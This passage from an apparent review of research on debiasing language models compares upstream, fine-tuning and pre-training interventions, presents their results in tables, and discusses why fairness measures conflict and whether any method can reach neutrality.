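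| Measure | No upstream debiasing | CDA | Context-Debias | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT effect size | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| Pronoun score | 1.30 | 0.41 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| Stereotyped words matched to the expected gender | 78% | 75% | 62% | 76% |
| Equal-opportunity gap, ordinary data | 13.5 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Equal-opportunity gap, swapped copies added | 12.2 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
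| Change after a swap, ordinary data | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Change after a swap, swapped copies added | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Context-Debias looked very successful on SEAT but made the pronoun score worse, while SentenceDebias did the opposite. SentenceDebias also made the linear classifier much less confident but only slightly less accurate. The gender signal was weaker, but a later classifier could still use it.

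None of the three methods changed the equal-opportunity gap by more than 0.5 points on its own. Adding swapped copies to the task data reduced it by 1.3 points, and combining those copies with CDA in pre-training reduced it by 1.9. Tokpo and colleagues present this combination as the best, but each of these figures varied by two or three points across the ten train-test splits, so the ranking is uncertain.

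On toxic comments, combining both methods worked better than using swapped task data alone for BERT, but not for ALBERT. In BERT, the gap in false positive rates between comments about men and women fell from 11.8 points to 6.5 with swapped task data alone and to 3.8 with both methods. In ALBERT, it fell from 11.5 points to 2.9 with swapped task data alone and to 3.8 with both.

SentenceDebias reduced the change after a gender swap from 5.1 to 0.7 points. A classifier can therefore give nearly the same answer when the gender in a biography changes and still have a large equal-opportunity gap, because men's and women's biographies differ in other ways. The swap test alone would make SentenceDebias look like a success for upstream debiasing.

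### Why the findings differ

The experiments targeted different biases. Jin and colleagues taught their upstream model not to rely on group names when detecting hate speech, then mostly tested it on hate speech from another source. Steed and colleagues, like Tokpo and colleagues, weakened general associations between words and hoped that this would help with a task the model had not yet seen. Steed and colleagues consider their results compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, whose upstream stage is itself a round of fine-tuning and so can overwrite bias from pre-training.

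The studies also measured bias differently. Jin and colleagues got their clearest improvements on template sentences and news articles from outside the task. On Stormfront's own posts, the gap in false positive rates barely changed, from 18.1 with ordinary fine-tuning to 18.0 with upstream debiasing, although few of the test posts mentioned the groups. Tokpo and colleagues also object to Steed and colleagues' use of a pronoun score to assess SentenceDebias. The method does not alter the model's internal layers, where the link between a pronoun and an occupation forms, so the score may exaggerate how much bias SentenceDebias removed. If so, Steed and colleagues' experiment with it is a weaker test of the bias transfer hypothesis than it appears.

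Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning undoes the debiasing because it can change every weight. Jin and colleagues tested this by freezing the debiased encoder and training only the new output layer. On Gab, this lowered the template gap from 12.2 to 7.8, but it also lowered F1 from 49.9 to 45.4. In the other two cases, bias increased. The Stormfront classifier flagged 35.4% of news sentences, up from 18.8%, and the tweet classifier flagged 35.2% of tweets in African American English, also up from 18.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder can't adapt to the task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

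They also looked at why debiasing sometimes survived when fine-tuning could change the weights. In the debiased hate speech model, group names had little influence on predictions, and small changes to the weights did little to increase it. The early steps of fine-tuning were therefore less likely to restore that influence.

### Freezing only the debiased parameters

Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, tried a compromise between freezing the whole encoder and freezing nothing. Like Xie and Lukasiewicz, they used CDA to train small additions to BERT. These were adapters, trainable prompts or LoRA matrices. They then froze the additions and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the task. A fourth version, sparse fine-tuning, instead changed a small selection of BERT's existing weights.

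The table compares these versions with ordinary fine-tuning and with debiasing all of BERT's weights before fine-tuning. The first column of figures shows the equal-opportunity gap on biographies, in percentage points. The other three are for hate speech detection on Gab. Two show how much false positive rates depend on racial terms, and one shows the F1 score.

| Version | Biographies, gap | Gab, gap on real posts | Gab, gap on templates | Gab, F1 |
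|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.05 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 68.8 |
| All weights debiased first | 12.86 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 62.5 |
| Frozen adapter | 13.22 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 67.4 |
| Frozen prompt | 11.98 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Frozen LoRA | 13.67 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 66.9 |
| Frozen sparse changes | 12.04 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 65.1 |

Frozen prompts were the only version that was never worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three bias measures. They also did better than debiasing all the weights before fine-tuning, so freezing the debiased part appears to help. But they narrowed the gap on biographies by only about one point, and adapters and LoRA widened it. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

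They also tested the additions on new data. When they moved the parameters trained on Gab to a larger hate speech collection, the gap on real posts was between 0.31 and 0.34, compared with 0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning. They put the parameters trained on biographies into a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of gender bias where the right answer is always "neutral", the frozen prompt raised the share of neutral answers from 2% to 21%. With the other versions, the share was 1% or 2%.

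Agarwal and colleagues did not test a model debiased only during fine-tuning, so their experiments do not show whether debiasing both before and during fine-tuning works better. On biographies, balanced training alone has produced much larger reductions in bias than any in the table.

### Moving the debiasing into fine-tuning

*Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) drops the separate debiasing step before fine-tuning. The paper first documents how bias returns after fine-tuning. Auto-Debias, an earlier method that equalizes a model's word predictions for different groups, lowered BERT's average SEAT effect size for gender from 0.35 to 0.14. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the effect size was 0.38, higher than the 0.29 of a BERT model that had not been debiased.

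Their alternative treats gender as something that should not affect the answer. They apply CDA to the training sentences that contain a gendered or stereotyped word, then add similar sentences from a collection of about 183,000. The model trains on all of them with the loss

L = L_prediction + τ × [mean(R) + variance(R)]

R is the prediction loss for each group's version of the data, and τ sets the weight of the added term. If R is 0.2 for the male version and 0.4 for the female one, the term in brackets is 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.31. If R is 0.3 for both, the term is 0.30. The term is therefore smallest when the model predicts well, and equally well, for both groups.

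The table gives average SEAT effect sizes for gender in BERT, before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. Zero is neutral.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After film reviews | After grammar | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| CDA | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
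| FairFil | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Causal-Debias | no separate step | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Causal-Debias had the lowest bias score on every task, and its task scores were slightly above those of ordinary fine-tuning. It also reduced racial bias in BERT on all three tasks, for example from 0.30 to 0.11 after fine-tuning on film reviews. It lowered RoBERTa's gender bias score from 0.41 to 0.17 after fine-tuning on the grammar task, but the task score fell from 57.6 to 54.1.

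The low bias scores depend heavily on the additional sentences. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method, removing these sentences increased bias the most. The added loss term mainly protected accuracy.

Causal-Debias beat methods that debias the model or its representations separately. But Zhou and colleagues did not apply it to a model that was already debiased, so their results do not show that two stages are better than one. Gender-tuning, which also acts only during fine-tuning, had lower scores on the grammar and question tasks. Both methods were evaluated mainly with SEAT, so the results do not show that decisions became fairer. Zhou and colleagues also warn against reading their results as complete removal of bias.

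Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias because it minimizes the average loss. They instead adapt distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss under the least favourable mix of training data. But ordinary fine-tuning does not always amplify bias. In eight of nine cases tested by Zhou and colleagues, it lowered the gender score of models that had not been debiased.

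### What early debiasing can and cannot replace

The evidence does not support debiasing a model once and relying on it to stay fair on every task. Jin and colleagues report the most favourable results for upstream debiasing, but they say that it does not rival debiasing on the task itself and that users still need to test their own models. The case for upstream debiasing is strongest when the later task resembles the one used upstream, or when users lack the group labels or resources to debias the model themselves.

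Adding early debiasing to later debiasing does not reliably help either. When Jin and colleagues transferred a model from Stormfront to Gab, applying their penalty at both stages instead of only the later one reduced the template gap from 4.2 to 3.4 and the share of news sentences flagged from 18.8% to 10.7%. When they transferred a model from Gab to Stormfront, using both stages raised the template gap from 3.8 to 4.5 and the share flagged from 16.3% to 17.4%.

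Early debiasing may matter more when no fine-tuning follows, because no task data override what the model has learned. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study from Apple, compared bias in language models before and after users adapted them with prompts. The two were correlated, with coefficients of at least 0.94 for gender in coreference resolution, and at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. None of the prompt-based debiasing methods it tested consistently reduced the transfer of bias across models, tasks and groups. The study suggests correcting the underlying model instead, although a correlation alone cannot show that this would work.

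## Changing the data during pre-training

Most upstream methods alter a pre-trained model after it has learned its associations. Changing the pre-training text acts earlier, but few researchers have tried it because it means repeating some or all of the most expensive stage of training.

### Feminine pronouns late in pre-training

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and copies saved throughout training. The models were trained on public text in a fixed, known order, so researchers can return to a saved copy, change one feature of the remaining text and repeat the rest of the training to see the effect.

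Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of pre-training, or 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a version that changed the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

The test is a multiple-choice adaptation of WinoBias. For example, the model is given a sentence about a mover and a librarian and chooses whether "him" or "her" could refer to the librarian. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral. The pronoun change lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring anti-stereotyped ones.

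Gender bias scores on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs also fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues left open whether the models' bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable. The models became only slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

The experiment shows that pre-training text causes some of the bias, and that changing the text late in training can still shift that bias. But the replacement went in only one direction, so it removed masculine pronouns instead of balancing the two genders. If the test calls for "him" and "her" equally often, a model that always answered "her" would score a neutral 0.5. Part of the improvement could therefore reflect a general preference for feminine pronouns, although that preference would not explain why the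 largest model scored below 0.5.

### Rewriting text for pre-training, fine-tuning or both

Qian and colleagues compared the two stages directly, using their rewriting model, which changes the race, age or gender of a person in a text. For pre-training, they took each stretch of 256 tokens, picked a demographic word at random and had the model rewrite the passage for another group. They replaced the originals with the new passages, so the amount of text stayed the same. They then trained FairBERTa, which has RoBERTa's architecture, from scratch, once on 16 GB of text and once on 160 GB.

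FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa on most intrinsic tests, but not for every attribute. With 160 GB of text, the share of word and sentence association tests that showed significant bias fell from 60.0% for RoBERTa to 36.7% for FairBERTa. The CrowS-Pairs gender score fell from 55.0 to 51.5, while the race score rose from 53.9 to 57.6. With 16 GB, the age score rose from 50.6 to 63.2, or about 11 of the benchmark's 87 age pairs.

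Qian and colleagues also rewrote the training examples for several language-understanding tasks, keeping the original labels. To measure bias after fine-tuning, they used the rewriting model to change the groups mentioned in the test examples and counted how many of the classifier's predictions changed. The table gives the average percentage of changed predictions over five tasks, and lower is better.

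| Where the rewritten text was used | 16 GB of pre-training text | 160 GB of pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Pre-training only | 4.25 | 3.57 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Both | 3.39 | 3.19 |

Rewriting only the fine-tuning data worked better than rewriting only the pre-training data at both sizes, and it required far fewer resources. Rewriting both gave the lowest scores, but the benefit over rewriting only the fine-tuning data was clear with 16 GB and just 0.04 points with 160 GB. However, rewriting the pre-training data kept average task performance at least as high as RoBERTa's, while rewriting the fine-tuning data lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

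The bias measure favours both interventions because the same rewriting model produced the training text and the test. It also measures consistency rather than equality between groups, as does Tokpo and colleagues' gender-swap test. Qian and colleagues warn against taking the name FairBERTa as evidence that the model is fair.

### Small models as a cheap test bed

Qian and colleagues trained FairBERTa on 256 GPUs, more than most university groups can use. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) looked for a substitute that needs less compute. BabyLMs are models built for a competition that limits the training text to 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. For their pre-training experiments, they chose LTG-Baseline, a BabyLM with a design similar to BERT's. It takes about 30 GPU-hours to pre-train, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

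They first checked whether BabyLMs acquire bias as larger models do. In both groups, models with better language ability tended to have higher bias scores. The correlation was 0.833 across nine BabyLMs and 0.753 across 16 standard models. Nine models are too few for a precise comparison, since the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96.

Words for men made up 2.07% of the BabyLM text and words for women 1.03%, compared with 1.83% and 1.30% in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. The BabyLM text also had a higher share of toxic sentences (3.12% against 0.95%), even though it includes children's books and speech addressed to children.

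As the most direct check, Trhlik and colleagues debiased both kinds of model with six methods, including SentenceDebias, INLP, CDA and dropout, and recorded how each method changed bias and language ability. Bias generally moved in the same direction in BERT and LTG-Baseline, though by different amounts. The canonical correlation between the two models' changes was 0.981. This is the highest correlation possible between a weighted mix of the two changes in one model and a weighted mix in the other. With so few methods, a high value can also arise by chance.

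Trhlik and colleagues next pre-trained LTG-Baseline on altered versions of its text and compared the results over the same number of training steps:

- **Gender-swapped copies.** CDA made the text 59% longer. It reduced bias and initially slowed the model's learning. Adding the same number of unswapped duplicates hurt language ability as much but reduced bias only a little.
- **Deleting toxic sentences.** This reduced bias considerably and made the model slightly worse at language. Deleting as many harmless sentences did similar damage to language ability, with a smaller drop in bias.
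- **Rewriting toxic sentences.** Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger chat model, reworded them without the toxicity. Bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriter passed on its own biases.
- **Changing race and gender.** Qian and colleagues' rewriting model altered 84.9% of the passages, nearly always by gender. Bias fell more than with CDA, and language ability improved slightly.

The comparisons with duplicated and deleted harmless sentences are the most valuable part of the study, because a model can look less biased when it is simply worse at language. The comparison models lost as much language ability, but their bias did not fall as much. CDA also gave similar results across four random seeds.

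However, the bias score averages results from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so these experiments don't measure bias in decisions. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the gains survived fine-tuning on a task. They recommend confirming promising methods on larger models before relying on them.

### Why cleaner fine-tuning data did not reliably help

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a system for cleaning any large text collection, but tested its effect on models through fine-tuning. It has four components:

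1. GPT-4.1 proposes words that refer to each group, and a person checks the list.
2. The system counts these words to measure how unevenly the text represents the groups.
3. Two language models find stereotypes and identify features of their wording. The system uses these features to score each stereotype's strength and deletes the strongest.
4. CDA replaces words for overrepresented groups with words for underrepresented ones. A more careful version skips sentences with political or historical content and has a language model check the grammar and facts.

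The measure in the second step is the demographic representation score:

DR = ½ Σᵢ |cᵢ / C − 1/M|

Here cᵢ is the number of words for group i, C is the total for all groups, and M is the number of groups. The test collection had 50 million tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. It contained 235,461 words for women and 592,243 for men, or 28.4% and 71.6% of the total. Each share is 0.216 from one half, so DR is ½ × (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216, compared with zero for equal representation.

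The table shows the score before and after each version of CDA. The last two columns give the percentage of 100 sampled sentences where a human judge approved the result, including decisions to leave a sentence unchanged.

| Attribute | Original DR | Simple CDA | Careful CDA | Correct, simple | Correct, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
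| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

For age and religion, simple CDA balanced the text but produced many bad sentences, while careful CDA changed too little to matter. Görge and colleagues explain that writers use gendered pronouns constantly but seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant. Swapping the age or religious group in a sentence therefore often makes it false or odd.

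They then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on the versions cleaned for gender. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included models fine-tuned on a similar amount of unaltered text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A BBQ bias score of zero is neutral. The next two columns show what percentage of the gendered words in the model's completions were female, calculated from the published DR scores. The prompts were phrases such as "The nurse is a", with ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male jobs. The last column is accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

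| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | "Female" jobs | "Male" jobs | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.1 | 0.112 | 71% | 21% | 60.0 |
| Unaltered | 60.3 | 0.016 | 60% | 20% | 53.6 |
| Simple CDA | 63.1 | 0.056 | 85% | 64% | 54.0 |
| Careful CDA | 62.5 | 0.077 | 74% | 53% | 54.6 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered text reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ more than either cleaned version did, so the cleaned versions' apparent improvement over the original model cannot be attributed to the cleaning. The smaller models also gave inconsistent results across benchmarks.

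The job prompts show that the cleaned text did change the model. With careful CDA, completions for stereotypically male jobs became almost balanced, while those for stereotypically female jobs moved slightly further towards women, probably because CDA only replaced male words with female ones. A sentence about a male engineer could become one about a woman, but so could a sentence about a male nurse, which strengthened an existing stereotype. The Pythia experiment also replaced pronouns in one direction only.

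Görge and colleagues add that the fine-tuning data, at 18.7 million tokens, may have been too small to override what the models learned in pre-training. Deleting stereotypes from that data would not necessarily remove those a model had already learned.

### Whether debiasing has to continue through every stage

From these results, Görge and colleagues infer that developers should debias throughout a model's life cycle, starting with the pre-training data. They acknowledge that they did not test this because pre-training a large model was too expensive. Their experiment shows that one kind of fine-tuning worked poorly, but not that the same data would have worked better in pre-training or that other kinds of fine-tuning would fail. Liu and colleagues' unlearning, which targeted stereotypes directly, brought the StereoSet scores of an already pre-trained Llama 3 model close to 50.

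Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, provide newer evidence for acting early. They measured bias in more than 780 model copies saved at different points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model, bias rose most sharply during the first 6.8% of pre-training, as the model acquired basic language ability. It then stayed roughly level, even through fine-tuning on conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervening during pre-training.

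That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They observed models during ordinary training, which was not designed to remove these biases, and tested no debiasing method. The Pythia experiment also shows that bias can still change in the last 7% of pre-training, long after it first appears.

It is also unclear which early changes to make. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models pre-trained on different selections of text. Leaving out Reddit moved gender scores closer to 50 on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but moved race scores on the two benchmarks in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, the same score varied by 3.94 points, so chance could explain effects of this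 size.

Testing the life-cycle claim requires comparing models debiased during pre-training, during fine-tuning, at both stages and at neither. Qian and colleagues made this comparison and found only partial support for the claim. Debiasing at both stages had a clear advantage with the smaller pre-training collection but almost none with the larger one.

### The cost of early intervention

The table compares compute use. The figures for partial Pythia runs are estimates based on the share of training repeated. The fine-tuning figure is based on the assumption of ten passes through Görge and colleagues' 18.7 million tokens at Pythia's pre-training speed.

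| Training run | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 20 |
| Pre-training LTG-Baseline | 30 |
| Pre-training BERT | more than 500 |
| Last 7% of Pythia 1.4B | 500 |
| Last 21% of Pythia 1.4B | 1,500 |
| Last 7% of Pythia 6.9B | 2,350 |
| All of Pythia 6.9B | 33,500 |

Repeating the last 7% of pre-training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model therefore takes more than 100 times as much compute as fine-tuning it once, and repeating all of it takes about 1,600 times as much. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that the original FairBERTa experiment used about 800 times as many GPU-hours as their BabyLM version, which would put the original at roughly 24,000 GPU-hours.

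A developer who is about to pre-train a model anyway has less extra work to do, mainly preparing the text, though this can still be substantial for a large collection. Qian and colleagues rejected one rewriting model because it was 16 times slower, even though it scored slightly better on some measures. Small models save the most computation in the repeated trials needed to find out which changes work. Trhlik and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours for all their experiments, not much more than it takes to pre-train BERT once.

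Early intervention can still be economical if many users share the cost, provided that the gains survive each user's own fine-tuning.

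## Whether any method reaches neutrality

Whenever developers intervene, whether they can make a model neutral depends on what they mean by the word. They could be making any of four claims:

- The model shows no difference between groups on one particular test.
- It shows no difference on any test.
- Nobody can recover a person's group from its representations.
- It treats groups equally in actual use.

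Several methods have reached zero measured bias on one test. Zhao and colleagues, for example, reduced the WinoBias gap until it was no longer statistically significant. The other three claims are harder to support, partly for mathematical reasons.

### Why fairness measures conflict

In the earlier example, a model screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20, so their base rates are 50% and 20%. Suppose the model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a precision (the share of selected applicants who are qualified) of 0.8 in both groups.

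| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Selected in total | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The equal-opportunity gap is zero, and a selected applicant is equally likely to be qualified in either group. But the false positive rates differ, so the model fails equalized odds. It also fails demographic parity, because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

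The difference in false positive rates follows from the other numbers, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and TPR the true positive rate. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The model could match the false positive rates by selecting 16 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 4, but its precision for that group would fall to 16/32, or 0.5. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the model never selects an unqualified person, which makes both false positive rates zero.

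Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, and both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so high-risk ratings could not be equally accurate for both groups without some difference in error rates.

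Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. Calibration means that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positive cases, in each group separately. The other two conditions are that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and that negative cases do too. Call these averages y for positive cases and x for negative ones. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to its number of positive cases, so

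p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side depends on the base rate. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1.

Neither result depends on how the model works, so both hold for every debiasing method. They apply to classifiers that predict occupations from biographies, since far more women than men are nurses, but not to StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. Neither the stereotype nor the anti-stereotype is a correct answer on those benchmarks, so a model could in principle score 50 on both.

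### Bias that remains after a zero score

A bias score of zero can also mean that the test no longer detects the bias that remains. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated this in *Lipstick on a Pig* with two sets of context-free word embeddings. For one set, the developers had projected out the gender direction after training. The other was GN-GloVe, which confines gender to a component that users discard. In both cases, the developers measured a word's bias by how far its representation extends along the direction from "she" to "he", and they had greatly reduced it.

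Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings, leaving out words gendered by definition. They then grouped the debiased embeddings of these words into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time for the projected embeddings and 85.6% for GN-GloVe, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9% of the test words in the projected embeddings and 96.5% in GN-GloVe.

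The bias survives because debiasing changes a word's distance from "he" and "she" but hardly affects its distance from most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A model that screens job applications could learn to penalize the whole cluster of words.

Some of the clustering probably reflects topic more than stereotype. The most biased words include "breastfeeding" on one side and "training camp" on the other, which useful embeddings should keep apart. Still, Tokpo and colleagues found gender information in debiased versions of BERT, so the finding is not limited to old embeddings.

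### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) presents a projection that provably removes all linearly recoverable information about an attribute. The proof uses the fact that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess of group membership if and only if the average representation is the same for every group. If the averages match, any linear score also has the same average in every group, and under the usual loss functions, variation around that average can only worsen predictions of group membership.

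The projection is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance. It is also much less destructive than INLP. To remove information about parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE eliminated 17 dimensions, while INLP eliminated 360 over 20 rounds and still left some information behind.

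LEACE changed BERT's representations of biographies so that linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. The equal-opportunity gap in predicting occupations fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier to the cleaned representations raised the gap to 15.8 points, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

Bias can survive perfect linear erasure. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.4, while half of another group scores 0.1 and the other half scores 0.7. Both groups average 0.4, so a linear classifier can't use the score to predict the group, but a nonlinear classifier can do so perfectly by checking whether the score is 0.4. An employer who selects everyone above 0.5 will take half of the second group and nobody from the first.

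The guarantee therefore does not rule out nonlinear recovery of the attribute or ensure equal decisions across groups. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear recovery without damaging the representation is impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. The guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the projection, so new data may reveal some of the attribute.

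*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves another limit, similar to the conflict between fairness measures. A projection can equalize the groups' average representations across everyone, or separately among the qualified and the unqualified. If the proportion of qualified people differs between groups, it cannot do both without destroying all linear information about who is qualified.

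In the job applicant example, let d be the difference between the average representations of qualified and unqualified applicants. If qualified applicants have the same average representation in both groups, and so do unqualified applicants, the groups' overall averages still differ by 0.3d, because 50% of group A and only 20% of group B are qualified. That difference is zero only if d is zero, in which case no linear classifier can identify qualified applicants.

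He and colleagues tested this on images rather than text. After LEACE, all four models they tried on photographs of faces still revealed attributes among images with the same label. In chest X-rays, the representations still revealed which patients had a chest tube among those with the same diagnosis. A standard check that ignored the diagnosis would have suggested that the projection had worked, because it did worse at detecting the tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

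Even complete erasure would not ensure equal treatment in every sense. If a model's representations contained no information about group, its decisions would satisfy demographic parity, meaning it would select the same share of each group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, but A has 50 qualified applicants and B has 20. A model that selected 35 applicants from each group would reject at least 15 qualified applicants from A and accept at least 15 unqualified ones from B.

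### Overcorrection and scores of exactly 50

Debiasing can also push a model past neutrality, so that it favours anti-stereotypes. Liu and colleagues call this bias polarity reversal. It can happen even when the loss, unlike DPO's, specifies the point of balance.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, fine-tuned models on sets of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned. The loss measures how far the predictions for each group are from the average prediction, so it is zero when all groups get the same predictions. The training targeted only gender and race. BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 58.01 to 50.00, the neutral score. But the race score for CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, went from 53.04 to 41.74, which is further from neutral, so balancing predictions on the training prompts evidently did not ensure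 balance on the test sentences.

BERT's gender score on StereoSet was 52.67, close enough to the neutral score of 50 that the difference could be due to chance. However, the score measures how often a model prefers the stereotype, not how strongly. A model that favours the stereotype by 99 to 1 on half the items and the anti-stereotype by 99 to 1 on the rest scores exactly 50. Another model that favours the stereotype by 51 to 49 on every item scores 100, although its preference is slight each time.

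Averages can hide opposite biases in real results too. After debiasing, TinyBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 46.22 overall on CrowS-Pairs. It scored 43.75 on pairs built around stereotypes and 61.29 on the smaller number built around anti-stereotypes.

### Side effects on other attributes

Lan and colleagues' training also changed BERT's scores for the seven kinds of bias it did not target. Five moved closer to 50, including religion, which went from 71.39 to 43.81. Nationality and age moved further from 50. The age score rose from 55.23 to 63.22, a difference of about seven of the benchmark's 87 age pairs.

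Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) studied such side effects systematically in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* They ran 160 experiments with four debiasing methods on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each experiment targeted one of StereoSet's four attributes and measured all of them. StereoSet's combined index, which reflects both bias and language ability, improved significantly for the targeted attribute in only 20.6% of experiments. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements of the other attributes.

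Some of these declines reflect damage to the models' language ability rather than an increase in bias. The religion results are also fragile because they rest on only 78 items. BiasEdit lowered the targeted attribute's stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, the highest share of any method, but that percentage includes any decrease as a success, even one that leaves the score far below 50.

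Side effects can be beneficial. Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, trained classifiers to detect toxic comments and debiased them for one attribute at a time. For each attribute, they added up how far each group's false positive and false negative rates were from the overall rates, in percentage points:

| Debiased for | Gender | Race | Religion |
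|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Debiasing for gender reduced religious bias as much as debiasing for religion did, but debiasing for religion slightly increased gender and racial bias.

Cheng and colleagues also found that one debiasing step can interfere with the next. They scored bias in context-free word embeddings, with higher scores meaning less bias. Projecting out race alone raised the race score from 0.892 to 0.925, but projecting out gender first and then race left it at 0.892. Removing both together raised it to 0.924, so the interference came from doing the steps in sequence.

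### Combinations of attributes

Suppose that a classifier has these true positive rates, with the same number of qualified people in each of the four groups:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| White | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The equal-opportunity gap is zero for gender and zero for race, but qualified Black women and white men are 20 percentage points less likely to be selected than other qualified candidates.

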